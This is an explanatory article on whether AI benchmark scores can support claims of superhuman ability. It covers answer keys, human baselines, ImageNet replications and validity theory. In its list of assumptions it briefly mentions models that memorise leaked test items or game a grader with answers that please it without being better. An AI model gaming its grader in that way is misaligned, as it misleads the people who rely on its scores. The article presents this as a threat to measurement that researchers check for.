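# Whether AI benchmark scores can be trusted beyond human level

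## What it means to score above human level

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use it to compare AI systems with one another or with people. One of the best known, MMLU, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that technology executives now recite their MMLU scores to shareholders. When a system scores above people on such a test, the score can be accurate and still not support either of two conclusions that many readers draw from it: that the system would also beat people at the work the test resembles, or that its ability now extends past the point where people can check it.

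*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard benchmark design as a sequence from dataset to answer key to grading. The answer key holds the answers that the benchmark treats as correct, and human experts usually write or check it. The ground truth is the answer that is in fact correct, whether or not anyone knows it. The two match on an arithmetic test unless someone made a mistake, but they can differ more seriously on a set of medical scans, where the key records what doctors concluded and the ground truth is whether the patient has the disease. These differences do little harm while a system is much weaker than the people who wrote the key, because nearly all of its disagreements with the key are its own mistakes.

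Saying that a system scored "above human level" also requires a human baseline, the score that a stated group of people reached on the benchmark under stated conditions. The meaning of the claim depends heavily on which group and which conditions were used.

### Whose level counts as human

Burden (2024) points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that "super-human performance" is a vague term. It can mean better than the average person, the average expert, any individual human, or humanity as a whole. Burden is most concerned with the last sense, because at that level solutions are either impossible to verify accurately or too expensive to verify.

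The average person is the easiest of these baselines to beat, but even the average person's score is hard to measure. The forum post *Superhuman Isn't Well Specified* compares OpenAI's o3 model with paid online crowd workers on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The model scored 87.5% and the average worker a little over 75%. A commenter replied that the workers' figure seemed to come from the easier training puzzles, and that they averaged about 64% on the evaluation set. The model beats the average worker on either figure, but neither figure measures how well people who are good at puzzles would do.

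Other yardsticks fall between the average person and the best expert. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The Levels of AGI scale, restated in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), uses percentiles of skilled adults: the 50th for "competent", the 90th for "expert" and the 99th for "virtuoso". The choice of yardstick can change the date of a milestone by years. According to *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise*, the leading models passed average people on technical and scientific benchmarks in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025, but still trailed top performers.

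A human baseline can also let people work in groups and use tools. FrontierMath is a set of 300 mathematics problems that range from upper-undergraduate level to ones that challenge Fields medallists. Epoch AI, the research organisation that released it, tested people on a sample of 23 problems at an event on 30 March 2025, announced as *FrontierMath competition*. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports the results. Eight teams of four or five strong mathematicians had four and a half hours, and could search the internet and write code but not use generative AI. The average team solved 19% of the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium solved 22%, more than the average team but less than the teams' combined score of 35%, which counts every problem that at least one team solved.

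Neither figure is obviously the right one. No team had experts in all four advanced fields tested, so the average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do. Pooling the teams gives people eight attempts at each problem, while the model had one. The sample's mix of difficulty also differed from the full benchmark's. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to correct for this, the two baselines rose to about 30% and 52%, though it doubted that the correction was sound. By December 2025, according to Marro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 40.7% on the benchmark's three main tiers, so whether it was above human level depends on which adjusted baseline is used.

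From here on, "superhuman" means better than the best human experts at a task, unless the text names another group.

### Transfer and upward extrapolation

A critic of the timeline in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* objected that it could not be quite true, because average people, generalists and domain experts all remain employable. This objection is about transfer, meaning whether a benchmark result holds on other tasks and especially in real work, rather than about the scores themselves.

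GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, passed the bar exam, which law graduates in the United States take to qualify as lawyers. Burden accepts the result but denies that it shows an ability to practise law as well as a human lawyer. The exam is a useful signal about people because those who pass tend to have other abilities that legal work requires. AI systems are a different population, and nobody has established that correlation for them. This matters because, in Burden's view, the purpose of evaluation is to predict how a system will perform after the test.

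Upward extrapolation means using a model's performance at levels people can check to infer its performance above them. Suppose a model agrees with expert radiologists on every scan they can read with confidence, then reports a cancer on a scan where no radiologist sees one. Its record on the other scans is a reason to take the report seriously, but the answer key cannot show whether the report is correct, because the key came from radiologists. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim uses such a scan to show that a correct answer can lower a model's score. If the model is right about the cancer, the benchmark still counts its answer as an error, and the model looks worse than the doctors. A tumour that doctors can see might appear a year later and confirm the report, but Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would go back to compare.

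The two inferences fail for different reasons. Other lawyers can judge a brief that GPT-4 wrote, so people can resolve doubts about transfer by looking at more of its work. Having the same experts study the scan further does not help. Some claims need both inferences, such as the conclusion, drawn from exam questions, that a system will give better medical treatment than any doctor could.

### Grading chess programs

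Manheim explains the problem with upward extrapolation through an imagined history of computer chess. In 1970, the program Mac Hack VI plays decently and wins some tournaments but is no match for a grandmaster, so researchers measure progress by asking grandmasters to grade its moves. This would have worked for decades, because a move that a grandmaster called a blunder generally was one, and programs with better grades would have been better programs. The method would have stopped working in the late 1990s, because the moves that grandmasters prefer are not always the moves that win. A decade later, every serious chess program was stronger than the best humans, and human grades would have been useless for measuring further progress.

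In a hypothetical test of 100 chess positions, each with one best move, grandmasters find that move in 80. Their choices in all 100 positions form the answer key.

- A weak program finds the best move in 40 positions, all of them easy enough for the grandmasters too. If its mistakes never match theirs, it scores 40, which is what it deserves.
- A program as strong as the grandmasters also finds 80, but it goes wrong in different places. If its mistakes fall independently of theirs, the two agree on the best move in only 64 positions (80% of 80), and it scores about 64.
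- A perfect program scores 80. It loses a point on each of the 20 positions that the grandmasters misjudged.
- A program that copies the grandmasters, mistakes included, scores 100.

The grades go from accurate to misleading somewhere between the weak program's level and the grandmasters', with no visible sign of the change. Above that, the program that imitates people gets higher grades than the one that plays perfectly.

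Computer chess had a real test of roughly this kind, designed by Ivan Bratko and Danny Kopec in 1982. According to Kopec Chess Services, it had 24 positions, nearly all with a single move deemed best, and players had two minutes on each to name up to four moves in order of preference. They scored a full point for putting the best move first, half a point for putting it second, and less for putting it third or fourth. Benn and Kopec's *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated* says that for a decade this was the only systematic and published way to assess chess programs. *The Bratko-Kopec Test Revisited* found that the recognised best programs also did best on the test, but warned that other things, such as good use of time, mattered far more to playing strength than results on any set of test positions. ChessBase's *IM Daniel Kopec dies at 62* remarks that the test has since lost its significance.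 It gives no reason, but programs may have become too good at the 24 positions. The episode is therefore good evidence that an expert key can rank programs that play worse than the experts, but much weaker evidence about how such a key fails later.

Chess avoided the problem because programs can play one another, and the rules determine who won. A rating system then uses many results to estimate how far apart the players are. In the usual system, Elo, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, which is about 0.76 for a lead of 200 points and 0.91 for a lead of 400. No step requires a person who understands the moves. Stronger opponents also make the test harder, so it stays difficult as long as they keep improving. A grandmaster playing against the programs would learn much less about their strength, since a slightly better program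 and a vastly better one would both win. Manheim says games between programs are how we know that chess engines did not pull far ahead of the best grandmasters until about a decade after Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Outside games, too, rankings seem to hold up better than scores. Hardt reports in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that image-recognition models keep much the same order from one dataset to another, although their accuracy changes. But ranking models against each other does not show whether any of them is better than people. Chess ratings show this only because programs have also played humans. Two radiology systems that disagree about a scan cannot settle the question by playing each other, which is why Manheim thinks the chess solution fails outside competitive domains unless some other objective measure exists.

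### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

For most of the history of AI testing, people were so far ahead of AI systems that the limits of human answer keys were hardly noticeable. On many tests, people no longer have that lead. The best systems now score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation. An early case was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it. In mathematics, the time between a test's release and near-maximum scores has shortened. Marro and colleagues count roughly three years from the 2021 release of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, until a language model passed 90%. The model Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 problems of AIME, a US contest for strong high-school students, as soon as they came out. By May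 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as clearly saturated, along with many older benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) observes that researchers now create new benchmarks, and models solve them, with "clockwork regularity".

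A perfect score shows only the minimum ability a system has. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, Google's Gemini Deep Think earned 35 of 42 points in 2025. In July 2026, two systems earned all 42 under the official grading, according to Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*. The institute tried to convert such results into a "Math IQ" based on how few people could match them. It could only put the figure at 177 or higher, because the series of human contests it used for comparison ends at that level.

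AI systems have begun to solve problems that no person had solved. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with proof-checking software. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that some people wondered whether this was the beginning of advanced superintelligence. The proof is superhuman work by any of the definitions above, but inferring superintelligence from it requires an argument about other kinds of work, many of which have no proof checker.

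Researchers disagree about how much measurement is still possible. Marro and colleagues describe a "post-comprehension regime", in which benchmarks can no longer detect significant improvement in the best systems. People may be unable to write hard enough questions, verify a proposed answer key, assess a long answer as a whole, or tell a difficult question from a badly posed one, and any one of these failures is enough to cause this. Marro and colleagues think it has already started. Epoch AI is less worried. Older reasoning tests were text-only, quick to take, easy to grade and within the reach of human experts, and test-makers can give up any one of those features. For instance, they can set open mathematical problems whose solutions a computer program can check, which keeps grading easy even though no person knows the answer.

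How well that remedy works depends on the subject. It suits much of mathematics, and Manheim himself expects people to notice when AI proves things that humans cannot. He is less optimistic about medicine. A system that chose treatments better than doctors do might prescribe a drug they believed would harm the patient. The doctors would reject the advice as a mistake and the patient would never take the drug, so there would be no outcome to show who was right.

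## The assumptions behind a reported superhuman score

Someone who reports that an AI is "better than the best human experts" is drawing a conclusion from a measurement, its benchmark score. Educational testers have long had to defend the same kind of step, from a pupil's marks to a claim about what the pupil can do, and they call the study of it validity theory. In Michael Kane's version, validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores, not to the test itself. For example, an arithmetic test can support the claim that a child knows how to add without supporting the claim that the child will do well in physics.

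In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka apply Kane's approach to machine learning. They write it as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M and a set of assumptions A, called validity conditions, together imply an inference I. Anyone who wants to make a claim from a score states the claim exactly, lists conditions under which it would follow, collects evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the claim to what the evidence supports. Following Kane, they compare the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge, where one failed span can close the whole bridge. A model may still be superhuman even if the argument for that claim fails.

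### From a score to a decision

The most modest inference is generalization, from the items in the test to further items of the same kind. A model's empirical error is its average error over the *n* test items,

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ),

where *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's answer to item *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ is the answer in the key, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. Its expected error, E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)], is the average it would reach on an unlimited supply of such items. The first is a good estimate of the second if the model is independent of the test items (so it did not train on them, for example), if the items are independent draws from one source, and if there are enough of them. These conditions are standard in machine learning, and researchers know a good deal about how far they can relax them. But *Y* is the answer key's answer and not the ground truth, so generalization establishes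 only how often a model will disagree with the key.

The extrapolation inference goes from one benchmark to other benchmarks for the same task. It requires that performance stay stable across related problems and data sources, and that scores under one metric be informative about scores under another. Despite its name, the inference is a form of transfer to other tests that also have answer keys. The framework has no separate step for extrapolating upward, so a claim about ability beyond what humans can check needs conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka do not list.

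Conceptualization is the step from the benchmarks to the task itself, such as classifying images or diagnosing patients. The benchmark's problem has to capture the essentials of the task, the data have to represent the task's parts, and the metric has to reflect what counts as doing the task well. Support for these conditions comes mostly from argument and knowledge of the field, because no dataset contains the whole task.

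A decision inference uses a model's performance to justify an action. The decision rule has to reflect the benefits and drawbacks of acting, treat different groups fairly, and avoid harmful side effects on the wider system. For instance, energy companies use weather models to plan how much fossil-fuel power to hold in reserve. The model with the lowest average error could be a bad choice for them if its few large errors fell on the coldest nights. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) likewise argues that developers of AI systems that governments regulate must show validity for the particular claim and use, and that predictive performance alone does not show it.

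### What happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In the contest built on it, programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes, including picket fences and miniature schnauzers. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared in early 2015. Many researchers treated the contest as a measure of general progress in image classification.

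In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test to see whether models would score as well on new photographs. They took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, the same source as the originals, uploaded in a similar period, and gave online crowd workers the original instructions for checking the labels. Every model did worse on the new photographs, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 83% to 72%. When allowed five guesses per image, it fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. Chance cannot explain drops of this size, since with 10,000 images it moves a score by only about a point.

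The newest programs lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than older ones did. If the drop had come from researchers tuning their programs to the old test images for years, the newest programs, which had the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most. Across the programs, accuracy on the new images was about 1.11 times accuracy on the old ones, minus 20.2 points, so a one-point gain on the old test came with a gain of about 1.11 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They supported this with a second test set, made only of the images that the most crowd workers had accepted as correctly labelled. Average scores on that set were 2.1 points higher than on the original test.

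Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then explained how harder images had got in. Recht's team had matched new images to old ones by the share of workers who accepted each label. With only about ten workers per image, that share is noisy, so some doubtful photographs scored high by chance and passed for clear ones. When Engstrom's team asked 40 workers about each image, the workers accepted 85.2% of the old labels on average and 80.7% of the new ones. After the team corrected for this noise, only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop, give or take 1.5, remained unexplained. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to a different cause. More of the new photographs show several objects, but the answer key accepts only one.

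These explanations give more reason to doubt the scores than to doubt the models. A careful team followed the original procedure as closely as it could, but its test set still differed in difficulty by enough to change every score by more than ten points. An accuracy of 83% therefore applies to a model on one particular set of images and is a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere.

### Why the ranking survived

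The models ranked in almost the same order on the new images as on the old ones. The top model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but the weakest models kept their ranks. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who review similar findings from other image collections, conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not about how accurate they are in general.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ and each program has a skill *s*, and the program classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If difficulties in a test follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the program's accuracy on the test is

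Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

A harder test has a higher μ, which lowers every program's accuracy. But accuracy rises with *s*, so the more skilful program stays ahead on any such test. With σ = 1 and μ = 0, for example, programs with skills of 1.4 and 1.0 score 84% and 76%. Raising μ to 0.5 cuts their scores to 74% and 64%. The order is the same and the gap widens slightly, as it did on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues present this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

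The argument depends on everyone finding the same images hard. That is plausible for programs that learned from the same training images by similar methods, but much less so for a program and a person. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) compared people and programs directly. Five of the researchers trained themselves on the 1,000 classes and then labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new photographs. The scoring accepted any label that reviewers had judged correct for the image, which removes the problem of photographs with several objects. The table compares the five researchers with the model that scored highest on the old images, a network trained on a billion pictures from Instagram.

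| | Old images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

The model beat two of the five people on the old images but scored lower than all five on the new ones. The margins of error are around one to two points either way, so its loss to person A could be luck. But no person's score moved by more than a point between the two sets, while every model tested lost 5 to 8 points. Photographs that made crowd workers hesitate were harder for the models but not for people who had studied the classes.

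Calling a model "superhuman" ranks it above people. Dropping the absolute scores and claiming only that the model is ahead doesn't make the claim safe, because ImageNet shows that a ranking can be reliable among models but not between models and people.

The choice of classes also affected the comparison. The contest's organisers added 90 dog breeds to make it harder, and people lose many of their points on fine distinctions among animals. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person scored above 99% on both sets of images, while the best network scored 95% and 89%. People would have been further ahead if the contest had included fewer dogs, and the task of classifying images doesn't require any particular number of them.

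Even among models, rankings become unreliable when the top scores are close together. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and rated 29 as highly saturated, because the gap between the first and fifth models was small compared with the uncertainty in their scores. Its cautious method treats a test of *n* items as if it had only √*n*, so that 10,000 questions count as 100. Some of these models may therefore be easier to separate than the rating suggests.

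### What "superhuman at Y" takes for granted

Suppose a company announces that its model is superhuman at reading chest scans because it scored higher than a group of radiologists on a benchmark. This claim depends on at least six assumptions, and evidence could count against each one.

1. *The answer key stays right above human level.* Better evidence about the same items would refute this if it sided with the model against the key, as a later biopsy might. Something similar happened on ImageNet. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new and more careful labels for the test images and found that the original labels were no longer the best predictors of the new ones. Measured against the new labels, the gains of recent models also shrank substantially. In this case people could repair the key, since looking at a photograph more carefully was enough.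 No such repair is available for a tumour that no radiologist can see.

2. *The people had a fair test.* The assumption fails if similar experts score higher once they have proper training, time and tools. Shankar's five labellers scored 3 to 9% better than the models that had prompted the first superhuman claims about ImageNet.

3. *The items represent the work.* Here the thing to look for is a part of the job that has no items, or a second set of equally relevant items on which the ranking changes. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, built a search tool that finds test items for a described use across more than 20 benchmark suites. Items for programming turned out to be mostly in the language Python, and changing the request to the language Go sharply reduced the supply. The models that did best on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could come near the bottom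 when the items asked them to complete a passage instead. Since the format changed along with the content, that reversal does not show which models know more about Hinduism, but it does show that one test is not enough to tell.

4. *The difficulty scale continues upward.* Whatever makes one scan harder than another for radiologists has to go on predicting what is hard for the model, including on scans that defeat every radiologist. Recht's skill-and-difficulty formula fitted models with accuracies between 21% and 83%, and nothing in the fit guarantees that it holds outside that range. The assumption would be false if the model's results on very hard cases, once their answers became known, departed from the trend on easier ones. A second warning sign would be two measures of difficulty that agree on ordinary cases and disagree at the top.

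5. *No new kind of error appears.* People know what a bad radiologist's mistakes look like, and the benchmark was probably designed with those in mind. A very strong system might make few of them and still fail in ways that no radiologist would. Image classifiers already do something like this, since small corruptions of an image can cause sharp drops in their accuracy. One well-documented class of such failures would refute the assumption. Failing to find any is weak support for it, because a test without suitable items cannot bring the failures out.

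6. *Neither leaked answers nor gaming of the grader raised the score.* A model that met the test items during training may have memorised the answers. The evidence to look for is a drop on newly written items of the same difficulty, larger than the drop for models that could not have seen the old ones. The comparison with other models is essential, because on ImageNet every model dropped and memorisation was probably not the reason. Gaming means producing answers that please the grader without being better. A second grader with different weaknesses can expose it, and so can the eventual outcome of the case.

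Ordinary research can largely settle whether the radiologists had a fair test, whether the scans resemble those in a hospital, and whether the answers leaked. Extrapolating beyond human level depends most on the assumptions about the answer key, the difficulty scale and new kinds of error. A larger test with the same kind of answer key would not reduce the uncertainty about any of these three.

### Measuring validity from the scores themselves

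Some researchers have tried to use statistics to work out what benchmarks measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the usual kinds of evidence. Content validity is how fully a test covers what it is supposed to measure. Criterion validity is how well its scores correlate with an outside result, such as performance in real use. Convergent evidence is correlation with tests of related things, and discriminant evidence is a lack of correlation with tests of unrelated things. These last two are relatively easy to collect because they require only scores.

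Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They set aside four saturated benchmarks and four on which formatting problems distorted the rankings, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" name different abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. Apart from summarisation, the rankings barely distinguished one labelled capability from another. Answers to individual questions showed the same pattern. A single underlying ability predicted the models' answers on reasoning and knowledge tests about as well as two separate abilities did.

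Safety tests had the opposite problem. Benchmarks with the same label, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often ranked models quite differently, and some correlations between them were close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof that the tests are bad, since a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things. But BBQ, a popular test of social bias, does seem to be mislabeled. For example, a model might be told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy are closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests.

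The way a test was scored mattered at least as much as its subject. Desai and colleagues tried to predict how similarly two benchmarks would rank models from whether the benchmarks shared a concept and whether they shared a format. A shared format had about twice the weight of a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). The clearest divide was between tests graded by another AI model, called a judge model, and all other tests. Judge models may reward something other than quality, which would undermine the assumption that nobody games the grader. But writing an answer may also take different abilities from choosing one, and the correlations cannot distinguish between these explanations.

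A claim that a model is "superhuman at reasoning" is less specific than it sounds when it comes from a reasoning benchmark, because the same models would probably have scored highest on a knowledge test too. This does not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability, because Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, which could raise a model's scores on everything. The method can find a difference where a large one exists. It cleanly separated tests of refusing harmful requests from tests of refusing harmless ones, even though models that refuse more of one also tend to refuse more of the other.

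Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined general ability more closely, using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks. A standard factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities behind many scores, found one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Scores on that factor rose with model size, which explained almost half of their variation (*R*² = 0.474). Kearns concludes that the "general ability" reported by earlier researchers is best explained as a stand-in for size. The correlation does not fully support that conclusion, because a factor for general ability would also track size if larger models really are better at nearly everything.

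*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* points out that several indicators can agree because they share a bias. This limits what correlations of this kind can show, especially for superhuman claims. If the human experts who wrote the answer keys for ten medical benchmarks all hold the same mistaken belief, the benchmarks will agree, and a model that answers correctly will lose points on all ten. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that averaging many tests cannot secure validity by itself. Researchers also need a theory of which abilities should go together and which should not, so that they can check the scores against its predictions. No such theory is widely accepted for language models.

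Kearns also ran a small experiment to test whether lower scores could predict higher ones. For each task, he estimated the models' abilities from the other 18 tasks, used the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining task to fit the relationship between ability and score, and then predicted the top 20%. With his own method, the average squared error rose from 0.86 on the scores used for fitting to 1.16 on the top scores. A rival method's error rose from 0.91 to 1.47, but the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Predicting from model size alone was much less accurate, with the error rising from 1.70 to 3.56. On 13 of the 19 tasks, his method's error was lower for the top scores than for the scores used for fitting. Most of the increase in its average error came from two tasks. The error rose from 1.69 to 5.88 on working out when somebody could have done something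 from a schedule of events, and from 0.48 to 4.84 on deciding who is telling the truth in a chain of statements. All 19 tasks have known answers, so Kearns could see which predictions had failed.

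## How the human side of the comparison is measured

A human baseline comes from an experiment on people. Researchers have to decide whom to recruit, what to pay them, how much time and how many tries to give them, which tools to allow, and whether to report the score of the average participant, the best one or the whole group pooled. Each of these decisions changes the score a model must beat to count as superhuman.

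Most papers that introduce a benchmark for language models report no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of these papers from the leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A language model narrowed 2,189 candidates to 522, then 29 specialists picked the final set and answered questions about each paper. They recorded a human baseline 146 times and none 305 times, so about a third of the papers had one. (The two counts add up to slightly more than 445, but the proportion is about the same.) Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

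Papers that give a human score often leave out how it was measured. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks made up of questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. One report mentioned a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the studies may still have been careful, but readers can't tell whether they were.

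Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper that human baselines need more rigour and transparency, and they provide recommendations and a reporting checklist. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, cite that paper for common faults in human baselines: small samples of people who were easy to recruit, different questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why.

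### The same pictures under four conditions

Kang and colleagues also measured how much the missing details matter. They took 960 questions from ten image benchmarks and cut each to two possible answers, so that guessing would score 50%. Participants saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds, generally too short to move their eyes, or for as long as they liked. They read the question before or after seeing the picture.

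The 100 people who took the test online scored 66.9% when they glimpsed the picture and read the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they knew the question and could take their time. Of 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the first score and 6 beat the second.

The second condition is fairer because it is closer to how models take these tests. Kang and colleagues recommend it as the standard but warn against treating it as the limit of human ability. One of the ten benchmarks, V\*, asks about small details in large pictures. Its creators reported a human score of 98.95%, but people in the new study scored only 60.6% even in the best condition. The published figure covers the full benchmark in its original format, so the two are not strictly comparable. Much of the difference is probably because the new participants saw each picture at a fixed size, at most 6.7 inches wide,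 and could not zoom in. A model that scores 70% on these questions would beat the new baseline even if it saw nothing that a person with a bigger screen would miss.

### Attempts and averages on ARC-AGI

The two averages for crowd workers on ARC-AGI, about 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the evaluation puzzles, come from the same experiment. For *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Most got five randomly chosen puzzles. Participants earned $10 for a session that averaged a little under half an hour, plus $1 if they had solved one randomly selected puzzle and described the solution adequately. They had three attempts at each puzzle, with no time limit, and learned after each attempt whether it was right.

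The training and evaluation sets each have 400 puzzles. LeGris and colleagues could not determine why people did worse on the evaluation set. An earlier estimate of human accuracy, 83.8%, was based on only 40 of the training puzzles.

| Attempts allowed | Average, training set | Average, evaluation set | Evaluation puzzles that at least one person solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% | 95.8% |
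| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

Cutting the attempts from three to one lowers the evaluation average by 16 points, more than the 12-point difference between the two sets. The evaluation average is also uncertain because some people quit, leaving incomplete data for 242 of the 946 participants. The three-attempt average would be 55.9% if those participants had failed every puzzle they skipped and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

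The last column is much higher because about ten people tried each puzzle. Even if only one person in five can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least one of ten solves it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The pooled score is good evidence that humans can solve the puzzles, which LeGris and colleagues call competence, but a poor guide to how any one person will do, which they call performance. They write that the averages show "how a paid Internet worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk will typically do" at that rate of pay. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) applies the same distinction to AI models and criticizes most studies for treating a model's accuracy as a good measure of its competence.

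OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, which is above every average in the table and below every pooled figure. The model tried each puzzle 1,024 times before answering, at a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle. It isn't clear how many attempts a person should get for the comparison to be fair.

### Parity in machine translation

An early dispute of this kind arose in translation. In 2018 a Microsoft team led by Hany Hassan announced that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for the machine's translations and for human ones. The raters judged sentences one at a time.

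Two groups re-examined the result that same year. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to compare the system's output with human translations. The translators preferred the human versions more strongly when they read whole documents than when they read single sentences. Some errors are only visible across sentences, such as using two different names for the same company. Toral and colleagues noticed that much of the Chinese text in the test was itself translated from English, which may make it easier to translate back. On text first written in Chinese, the human translations were rated higher. Professional translators were also better than non-experts at telling human and machine translations apart, and some of the human translations in the test had serious problems.

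These findings concern a 2018 system and don't show how well current models translate. They do show how easily a claim of parity can be overturned. A test with careless raters or too few sentences will also show no significant difference, so a weak experiment makes parity easier to claim.

### A baseline for the whole world

Crowd workers, students and a researcher's colleagues do not represent humanity as a whole. Romero and colleagues try to correct for this by estimating how everyone alive would do on a question. They start from tests with public human results, including the international school surveys PISA and TIMSS and a set of reasoning tests called ICAR. For each question, they give a language model the text, the answer, a description of the people who took the test and the share who got it right. They then ask it to estimate what share of the world's population would get it right.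 One example is a problem about walking speed that 19% of the 15-year-olds in PISA solved.

The estimated share *p* becomes a difficulty level,

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*),

where the base *B* sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. With *B* = 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that a single person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. If the model left the walking problem at 19%, its level would be 0.72. If it lowered the share to 5%, the level would be 1.30.

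Romero and colleagues also had a language model rate how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 5. They then estimated how quickly the share of people who succeed falls as each rating rises. A one-point increase divides that share by about 5 for knowledge, by only 1.6 for comprehension, and by about 32 for volume, which reflects how long a competent person needs for the task. A model at "level 4" in two abilities may therefore be far more unusual by human standards in one than in the other.

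To measure the error, Romero and colleagues gave language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked them to estimate the full sample's success rate, which the researchers already knew. The table shows the range of errors across five language models and, where reported, the error from using the subgroup's own rate as the estimate.

| Test | Average error with a language model's adjustment | Average error with no adjustment |
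|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 6.8 points |
| PISA | 8.7 to 11.2 points | not reported |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 12.9 points |

The adjustment clearly helped on ICAR, but on TIMSS most of the language models would have been more accurate without adjusting the number. Their estimates correlated moderately with the real differences between questions (about 0.59) for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia. For a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02, no better than chance.

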